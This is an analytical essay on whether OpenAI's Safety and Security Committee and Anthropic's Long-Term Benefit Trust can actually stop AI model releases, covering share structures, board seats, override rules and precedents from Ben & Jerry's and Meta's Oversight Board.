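The Foundation has a financial reason to favor faster releases. It owns shares in the company and holds a warrant that will give it more if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. When the Foundation's stake was 26 percent of the company, it was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $500 billion. A tenfold rise would take that to roughly $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this financial interest could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The temptation is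 weaker than a personal stake would be, because the money would go to the Foundation's charitable work and not to the committee's members. But a director could sincerely believe that a faster release would fund more charity.

OpenAI has since made the committee somewhat more independent. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. He is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement that a second director sit only on the Foundation's board by late October. The California agreement refers to a "current" director, which could conceivably mean someone already in office in 2025, but the Delaware Department of Justice's summary requires only that two directors stay off the company's board.

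If the four earlier members have stayed, two of the committee's five members are now independent of the company's board, compared with one in four before. Under Delaware's default voting rules, three votes decide when all five attend. Kolter and Christiano would therefore need the vote of at least one member who also sits on the company's board to block a release.

Still, Christiano probably makes a refusal more likely, because he has taken a public position on the danger. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other committee members took these issues seriously, but he wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by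 "externally verifiable behavior and results".

The staffing problem should be easier to fix. OpenAI's agreement with California obliges the for-profit company to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation can therefore insist on researchers who work for the committee. If the committee has none, the Foundation's directors have probably not insisted on them.

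Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, suggests one reason. When a lawyer at the *Musk v. Altman* trial asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the for-profit company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit can reasonably choose not to duplicate a research department, but the committee still needs people who can check what that department reports, especially about a model the company is eager to sell.

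The committee relies on OpenAI's safety staff for those reports, and the staff had a turbulent 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure shortly before the company disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

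In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the committee and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three deny leaking to the press and believe they acted within their jobs. Their letter gives only one side of the dispute, but fear among the staff would matter to the committee whichever side is right. Balesni also wrote that he had discussed some of his work with board members, so some directors do hear from researchers directly, but researchers who fear dismissal are less likely to talk to them.

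The committee may also get information from outside assessors. In November OpenAI began placing assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They could help the committee a great deal if they report to it directly and can raise problems that nobody asked them to look for.

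OpenAI could answer several of the critics' questions in the annual public report it promised the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon after September 2026, since the restructuring had closed in October 2025. The group wants the report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the committee has used its powers, and how it learned of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could disclose most of this without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

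### Would the committee's powers survive a stock listing?

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. The California Attorney General's agreement does not end the Foundation's powers when the company lists its shares. The Foundation keeps control over appointments as long as it holds its Class N shares, and the 21-day notice rule also covers a change of control.

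A listing would probably reduce the Foundation's share of the ordinary stock, making it easier for other stockholders to remove directors. If every share carries one vote, removal needs two-thirds of all votes, and the Foundation holds 26 percent, the other stockholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares (66.7/74). Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3 percent, which would lower that figure to about 86 percent. With a 15 percent stake, it would be about 78 percent.

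Even then, stockholders would have trouble removing directors they thought cared too much about safety, because the Foundation would appoint the replacements. They also have no vote on who sits on the committee, which belongs to the Foundation. Their influence would be less direct, because a delay that now costs OpenAI some revenue could also cut its market value by billions within hours, and nearly all the directors who choose the committee's members would also answer to stockholders.

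The approval right is harder to assess because the contract behind it is unpublished. A clause could end or narrow the right if OpenAI lists its shares, and only OpenAI and the officials who have seen the contract would know. The listing might settle the question, since Anthropic disclosed a good deal about its own trust in its share filing.

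## How much power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors, but it has no general power to stop a model. Company policy calls for the trustees' approval only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other developers' models already pose. Otherwise, the trust can influence a release only through the directors it picks. When Anthropic filed to go public, one of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty for about five months.

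### How the trust works

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. It spent the next two years testing the design for weaknesses, and in 2023 it created the Class T stock through which the trust elects directors. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer the design as an example to others.

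Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead. Its aim is the same as the company's, to develop AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must see that Anthropic balances this aim against its stockholders' financial interests, so a trustee who tried to shut down all of the company's commercial work would probably be breaking the trust's rules.

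Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their successors and serve one-year terms, so each needs the others' support every year. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before filling a seat, but the trustees make the decision. They can also ask the company for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit, according to the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

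In October 2026, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the first five. Paul Christiano, another of the first five, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Lichtenberg lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs had just joined, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

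None of the four is an AI safety researcher, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields trustees should have expertise in. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The lack of safety researchers would matter more if the trustees judged models themselves, but their main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may well be good at that. They still have to recognize when a director is too relaxed about a dangerous model.

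### From one seat to a majority

At first, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It gained the right to elect a second in July 2024 and a third, enough for a majority, that November. These dates come from AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post by a critic who obtained the company's charter documents from the State of Delaware. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four.

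The trustees were slow to use these rights. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Their appointees seem to have become a majority of the board only in April 2026, when the trustees chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. That was 17 months after the trust gained the right to appoint a majority. Their appointees lost the majority when Kreps resigned in May.

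In early October the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each of the six remaining directors. The trust had elected Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. By elimination, loops concluded that it had also elected Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Stockholders had elected the other three: chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

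Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie on the board unless he had a conflict of interest. So while the seat stayed empty, Dario Amodei could have won a vote that all three of the trust's directors opposed. The seat was still vacant in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article. A careful search might explain some of the delay, because few people both understand AI well and have no business that conflicts with Anthropic's. But filling seats is the trust's only general power, and it gives up a good deal of that power when it leaves one empty.

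### Does the trust have a say over a release?

When Anthropic introduced the trust, it said its board could weigh the public benefit when deciding, for example, whether to deploy a particular AI system. In most cases, however, management makes that choice. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that before that decision, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team studies how each new model might help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict who can use it or keep it from general use.

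The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this work. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. If loops is right about Liddell, the trust chose both members of the committee closest to Anthropic's releases. But overseeing a decision is weaker than having to approve it, and Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026) reports that Frazier, the law scholar, had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

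The exception depends on what other developers are doing. Suppose Anthropic's newest model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and its safeguards still leave a serious risk. If rivals already sell comparable models, Anthropic might argue that one more adds little danger. When its Risk Report, which sets out the case for going ahead, relies heavily on this argument, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This gives the trust a real approval right when competition makes a refusal most expensive.

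This right has two weaknesses. It comes from a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter. It also depends on someone deciding that a report relies "heavily" on the argument about rivals. If management gave more weight to its own safeguards and mentioned competitors only in passing, the trustees might never receive the report for approval. Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds.

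A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust can block important decisions. That is true of these Risk Reports but would be misleading about ordinary releases, which are part of the daily management that Popular AI found to be outside the trustees' authority.

The trustees do have a right to advance notice of some transfers. The certificate that AI Lab Watch read gave them five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the votes. The later certificate that loops read also required notice before the company transferred a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then ask their directors to object. But these notice rights don't cover model releases, and five days is very little time to replace a director.

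### The old rules for overriding the trust

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions a "failsafe" and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power, but it did not say how large they were.

AI Lab Watch later found numbers in the certificate of incorporation. A change to the trust's rights under the certificate needed the votes of at least 75 percent of the board, and stockholders also had to approve it in one of two ways. They could vote as separate groups, or they could vote together with the Class T stock left out. Both thresholds rose in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to a majority. (Preferred stock is the kind that investors in a private company usually hold, and the Series A holders were among Anthropic's earliest investors.)

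| Way of approving a change | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting stock | Majority | 75 percent |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50 percent |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75 percent |
| Or one general vote | 75 percent | 85 percent |

The board requirement protected the trust more than the stockholder votes did. On a board of five, 75 percent means four directors, so if the trust had filled three of those seats, a change would have needed at least two of its appointees. On a board of seven, it means six directors, including at least three of the trust's four appointees. But if the trust had only one appointee on a full board of five, the other four directors could have met the requirement without the appointee. The slow appointments therefore made the trust easier to override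 as well as less influential.

The two writers who studied the certificates came to different conclusions. In the September 2026 version, loops found no way for other stockholders to override the trust. Those stockholders could convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares only if the trust agreed. AI Lab Watch had noticed similar wording in the older version but suspected a misreading, because the wording seemed to protect the trust forever. If loops is right, the failsafe that Anthropic described had to be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was still private at the time.

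### What changed when Anthropic went public

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company filed its plans publicly on October 26. It priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on November 20, when Anthropic (2026) reported that it covered 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at that price.

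The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, held by a company they own together. The share has no claim on Anthropic's profits but carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Judging by Lichtenberg's share counts, the founders own only about 10 percent of Anthropic. If no majority of them agrees on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

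The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Outside investors used to elect one of those directors themselves, through a seat that Anthropic created in 2023 to represent them, but they now need the founders' agreement to elect anyone. This protects the trust somewhat, because shareholders who want faster releases cannot vote in directors to push for them, but it also makes the founders the main counterweight to the trust.

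The trust also lacks full control over its board majority. One of its four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust picks that director, or removes them without accusing them of wrongdoing, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats freely.

Suppose the trustees want the board to stop a release, and the three directors the founders elected want it to go ahead. The trustees can replace three of their own directors at will, so they can get a three-three split, and the designated director then casts the deciding vote. If that director favors the release, the trustees need either the nominating committee to accept a replacement or the employees to vote for one.

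Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects a company's nominating committee to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. The trust's power over the board therefore allows her to help decide whether the trust gets its choice for the fourth seat.

There is a sensible argument for giving employees a vote. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal failed because the staff would not accept it. If Anthropic's trustees had to win over the staff before replacing the pivotal director, the new board would be less likely to face a walkout. The drawback is that employees depend on the founders for their jobs, and many own shares that could lose value if a release is delayed.

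### Who can change or end the trust now?

Anthropic filed the trust agreement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 as part of its plans to go public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure would be very difficult because several parties have to agree. The two accounts are consistent if the founders and employees are among those parties. Most employees hold Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on limited matters.

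The percentages in the older certificate are a poor guide to the new rules because they depended partly on separate votes by preferred stockholders, and companies normally convert preferred stock into common stock when they go public.

On Mowshowitz's reading, neither public shareholders nor the founders can end the trust by themselves. Its survival then depends on whether the staff would refuse to side with the founders. They might refuse, since many people join Anthropic because of its mission. But a vote to override the trust would probably come during a dispute about a valuable model, when the founders could warn that the trustees were about to hand the lead to a competitor.

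The filing also covers what happens if the Class T stock no longer exists or passes to someone who does not share Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This would be much weaker protection than a trust that can replace directors, because Delaware law gives the beneficiaries of that purpose no right to sue.

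The trust should become more powerful once the founders' share lapses. The Class T stock has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outside buyer to take control quickly. However, the lapse could be decades away, and the releases that worry Anthropic most may come much sooner.

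A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could take the trustees to court, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name others who can. Anthropic, the voting trustees and the holder of the founders' share all have this right. Outside shareholders have it only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year, and they must stay above that level until the case ends. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price, so a large enough stake would probably cost on the order of $100 billion. A few very large funds acting together might be able to hold that much.

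AI Lab Watch worried that stockholders could use this right to undermine the trust. The high threshold makes that less likely. It also means an investor who thinks the trustees are neglecting safety would almost certainly have to rely on the company, the founders or the trustees themselves to sue.

### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic once promised to do more than the trust could have forced it to. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes a passage stating that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outpace the safeguards. People compared this to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. One longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than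 a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The trust had been entitled to elect a majority of the board for more than a year but had not yet done so. If loops assigned the seats correctly, trust appointees made up at most half of the directors at the time. Trustees who objected could have filled their remaining seat and replaced the directors they had already chosen. Together these steps could have produced a board majority opposed to the change, though neither would have guaranteed a different policy.

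The trustees may not have objected. A company that pauses alone could lose its lead to a less careful developer, and a reasonable trustee could conclude that this would leave the public worse off. Dario Amodei has since called for legislation to slow all the leading developers. In a statement that Anthropic published, Zachary Robinson, a trustee who left in January 2026, praised how the company's commitment to safety had endured as it grew. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause about a month later.

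The trust's existence did not keep Anthropic's pause commitment in place, whatever the trustees thought. The commitment would have been harder to remove if it had been in the company's charter. The trust's approval right over some Risk Reports has the same weakness, because it is not in the charter either. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is better protected, because OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California unless the state's attorney general consents.

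### Is the trust powerless?

John Morley of Yale Law School and two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, made the fullest case for the trust on the Harvard forum. They argued that laws and social norms do not yet constrain AI developers as they do the makers of other powerful technologies, so a company that wants firm limits has to build them into its own structure. In their view, Anthropic also needs commercial success, because it can lead on safety only if it leads in the technology. The trust should therefore be independent enough to protect the mission but not so independent that it wrecks the business.

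Morley, Berger and Simmerman treat the override rules as part of that balance. Nobody had run a company like this before, and trustees who pick their own successors could become careless, extreme or wrong. Having a way to correct them also partly answers Fried's objection in Fortune (2026) that investors cannot easily remove such guardians. The three lawyers helped to draft the design, so they are well placed to explain it but are not neutral judges of whether it works. Wilson Sonsini also advised Anthropic on its share sale.

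The best-known criticism, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. AI Lab Watch was slightly reassured to find no major problems in the certificate, but said that most of the important answers had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

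The complaint about secrecy was fair for three years. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might restrict how the trust appoints directors. The Wall Street Journal called the trust opaque four days before the filing. The trust agreement is now public, so critics can argue about its terms.

The trust has some power, since it can fill three board seats without anybody's permission and has a strong claim to a fourth. No investor can outvote it, and over several years it could change the kind of people who run Anthropic. But critics originally asked whether the trust could do something that powerful people at the company opposed, and appointing well-regarded executives whom Anthropic was happy to announce does not show that it can. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees,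 and said that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

Sharma proposes a more practical test for any AI company: who has the authority to pause, whether the company can afford a delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. Anthropic does well on money in the short run. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It could lose a quarter's revenue and still have most of its cash, and delaying one model by 90 days would cost far less. A long halt would be much harder because of its commitments to buy computing power. Anthropic is weaker on authority, because the chief executive usually decides whether to delay a model and also answers for the company's revenue.

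## What have outside boards at other companies been able to stop?

Before OpenAI and Anthropic, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's let people outside its investors' control overrule those investors. The arrangement began in 2000, and for two decades the independent directors sometimes got their way, but they then lost the dispute they cared about most. Outside boards at other companies have had narrower powers or none, and they have mostly stopped things the company could give up with little loss.

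### The agreement at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for social causes as well as profit. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, which attracted buyers. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and became its only shareholder, but to get the deal, Unilever agreed to a board it would not control.

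Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and nobody could remove any of them unless a majority of the nine asked.

These directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. The board could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most of its members reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give to the board, as Fried and Reiter describe. A decision about where to sell ice cream could easily fall under both the board's authority and Unilever's.

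The merger agreement's wording on enforcement was unusually strong. It stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order to prevent one, so the company had more than a claim for compensation to back a veto.

For 20 years Unilever and the directors settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. By the directors' account, they objected that this would betray the social mission, and Unilever kept the plant open. The company also stopped using genetically modified ingredients, one of the aims listed in the agreement. The directors still considered suing Unilever at times. Because the disputes were private, it is hard to tell how often each side gave way.

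### The Israeli license

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under license since the late 1980s. His territory included land that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the directors told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements there. A change to the license that October limited it to the State of Israel, but Zinger kept selling in the settlements. He apparently had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies from discriminating between customers by location.

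On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a sentence to the announcement, against the directors' wishes, promising that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that it did not reflect their position and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement.

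More than 30 US states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least half a dozen ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone had $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022. Two months later the chief executive announced his retirement.

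The cost to Unilever is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in the week of the announcement, when rising commodity prices were squeezing its margins, and later made an unpopular bid for part of the drug company GSK. The pension funds' sales, which are easier to attribute to the boycott, came to almost $1 billion, less than 1 percent of Unilever's value of about $150 billion at the time.

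### How the owners got round the directors

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently giving him the Ben & Jerry's business in Israel and the territories. He received the rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names, but not its English name. The directors' power to block licenses didn't stop the deal, because Unilever had moved the business out of the company whose licenses they controlled.

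The directors sued in July. Despite the clause about irreparable damage, the court refused to grant an emergency order because it was not convinced that Ben & Jerry's faced imminent harm. The two sides settled in December.

The settlement was confidential, but later court filings disclosed parts of it. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers or on direct support for them. These payments total at least $25 million. If the override recovered even 1 percent of the lower estimate of Unilever's losses, it brought in $100 million, four times that amount. Legal fees and undisclosed terms would add to the cost, but they would have to be very large to change the result. In the earlier inequality,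 *L* was small compared with *G*, and the veto failed.

The conflict continued after the settlement. Mittal chose groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused to approve them, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that November. They accused Unilever of blocking donations and social media posts and of threatening to dismantle the board, which Unilever denied. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the company's charitable foundation, saying its trustees had resisted an audit.

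Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The bylaws also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign it, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

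Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would then appoint the other independent directors. If so, the directors would no longer choose their own successors. In early 2026 the former directors, who had already lost their seats, asked a court for permission to challenge the changes, and they may still win.

### Do mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians may do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism is that they will do too little, because investors, partners, founders and staff all push them toward profit. But nobody they act for can dismiss them, and their mission is too open-ended for anyone to reward them for achieving it. They may therefore take a stand that hurts investors and also sets back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". At Ben & Jerry's, the directors wanted to end sales in the settlements,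 but Zinger can now sell there for as long as he likes. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman, after which the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

Fried and Reiter limit their argument to companies where investors and guardians want sharply different things. They think the bodies that control Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk have missions closely aligned with investors' interests. The Hershey Trust supports a school, so higher profits at the chocolate company mean more money for the school's pupils. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission-driven owners but no outside investors to overrule.

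| Company | Outside investors | Sharp conflict between mission and profit | Investors can remove the guardians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ben & Jerry's, from 2000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, before its listing | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a large majority |
| Hershey and Novo Nordisk | Yes | No | Not the main issue |
| Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia | No | No investors to conflict with | Does not apply |

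Like the Hershey Trust, the OpenAI Foundation will have more to give away if its company does well. But a risky release can raise the value of its stake while endangering the people the Foundation is supposed to benefit. Fried and Reiter count the Foundation's guardians as fully insulated because investors can't take away their powers.

Anthropic's failsafe, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", allowed a large majority of stockholders to end the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They argue that it lowers the risk of double trouble, because trustees who know that investors can remove them should back down before a dispute escalates. But the same fear makes the trustees less useful to the public, since they may also back down when the investors are wrong, a drawback Fried and Reiter acknowledge. If investors can easily use the switch, the trustees can do little more than advise.

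Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares. If Mowshowitz is right that the power to overrule the trust now lies with the founders and employees, the trustees have more reason to worry about the staff than about outside investors. That could make them more willing to impose a delay that only outside investors dislike, but less willing to impose one that threatens the value of employees' shares.

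Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to include a kill switch, but few companies may install them. Murati and Sutskever left OpenAI to start AI companies, and according to Gioino neither company adopted guardians. If only one or two developers have guardians, Fried and Reiter see little benefit to society, because rivals will take the profitable work that the guardians turn down.

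Fried also told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure hurt its valuation in a share sale, the company might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement. They could refuse. Ben & Jerry's lacked that protection because its agreement was only between the companies, and no public official had to approve a change to it.

### How strong is the evidence against guardians?

Three companies are a small sample, and Anthropic's trust has not had a public fight with investors. Counting two failures out of three also leaves out the 20 or so years that the Ben & Jerry's directors coexisted with Unilever before the conflict that ended the arrangement. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the arrangement worked well enough for those two decades, but reply that a governance structure has to survive a change of people. That is fair, since the Ben & Jerry's board took up the Israeli issue in earnest under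 a new chair.

The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without guardians. Without them, Unilever might have closed the Waterbury plant in 2008. If OpenAI's directors had never confronted Altman, he might have taken more risks, or the safety researchers who left might have stayed. Fried and Reiter say only that the directors "endangered or harmed" investors. Those investors kept their stakes, which later became far more valuable, so the harm was mostly a risk of losses that didn't happen.

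If the Ben & Jerry's directors aimed to end ice cream sales in the settlements, they failed completely, because the sales became permanent. But they also wanted to protect the brand, and the outcome partly did that. After 2022 the company no longer licensed those sales or profited from them, and the ice cream could not carry the English trademark. This was at best a consolation, since the directors still objected strongly to the deal.

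The same history could support the opposite conclusion, that the directors had too little power. KLP, Norway's largest pension fund and a Unilever investor, criticized the company for putting money ahead of a principled stand. The directors could block a license, but they could not block a sale of the business or stop the owner from rewriting the bylaws. If they had been able to do both, they might have held out, though Unilever's investors would then have borne more of the cost.

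Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. Anyone can check the dates and court filings, but his role is a reason for some caution about his judgments, such as the view he shares with Reiter that the boycott lay outside the company's historical mission. The mission statement in Ben & Jerry's articles was "nonpartisan", which supports that view, but it also included eliminating injustices in "international communities", which the directors could cite.

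The strongest lesson is that a veto is easier to defend when it is used within its agreed scope. The Ben & Jerry's directors used their power over the brand to take a position on a bitter international conflict, and Unilever could plausibly say they had gone beyond what it agreed to in 2000. If OpenAI's committee blocked the release of a model that had just failed a safety test, it would be acting much closer to its purpose, and its decision would be much harder to portray as a personal cause.

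### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook in 2018 gives some idea of what can happen at a technology company without outside oversight. It was in crisis over privacy, election interference and alleged involvement in human rights abuses, as Aswad, Carozza and colleagues describe in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*. They co-chair the Oversight Board that Facebook, now Meta, created in response, so they have an interest in the comparison. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had called for a kind of "supreme court" to make the hardest decisions about content. The board's 2019 charter gave it authority to overrule him on those decisions, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). No shareholder could do that, because Zuckerberg holds most of the company's votes.

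Users and Meta can both submit cases to the Oversight Board, which picks the ones it will hear. A panel of five members, at least one of them from the region concerned, considers submissions from the user, Meta, outside experts and the public. A majority of the whole board must then approve the panel's draft. Meta has to carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the board found that a deepfake of a local politician, which Meta had left up, contained hate speech against refugees, and it ordered Meta to remove the video.

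By 2026, Meta's Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, a Tech Policy Press essay by board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos. Meta must respond to the recommendations but can reject them. By the board's own count, Meta has carried out most of them at least in part. That is a good record for advice, but a company can adopt many small suggestions and reject the few that would cost it money.

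The board's binding power covers individual posts. Removing or restoring one costs Meta almost nothing, so its compliance is weak evidence of how a company would treat a veto over a product worth billions. The board can only advise on Meta's rules, which affect far more users. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticized the haste of these changes but had no power to delay them. In October 2026 its co-chairs resorted to a public statement about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board (2026)).

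*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the board has consistently avoided the hardest and most controversial questions, which it was created to answer, and has not offered meaningful measures of its effect. The board's most famous case gives this some support. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected to the lack of an end date, and it left the company to decide the penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. A defender could answer that the board was right to make Facebook write a clear rule instead of writing one itself.

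Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. It put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Unlike an annual budget, the trust protects members from a sudden cut after an unwelcome ruling. But Meta still decides whether to add money when the fund runs low, so the members depend on it financially in the long run.

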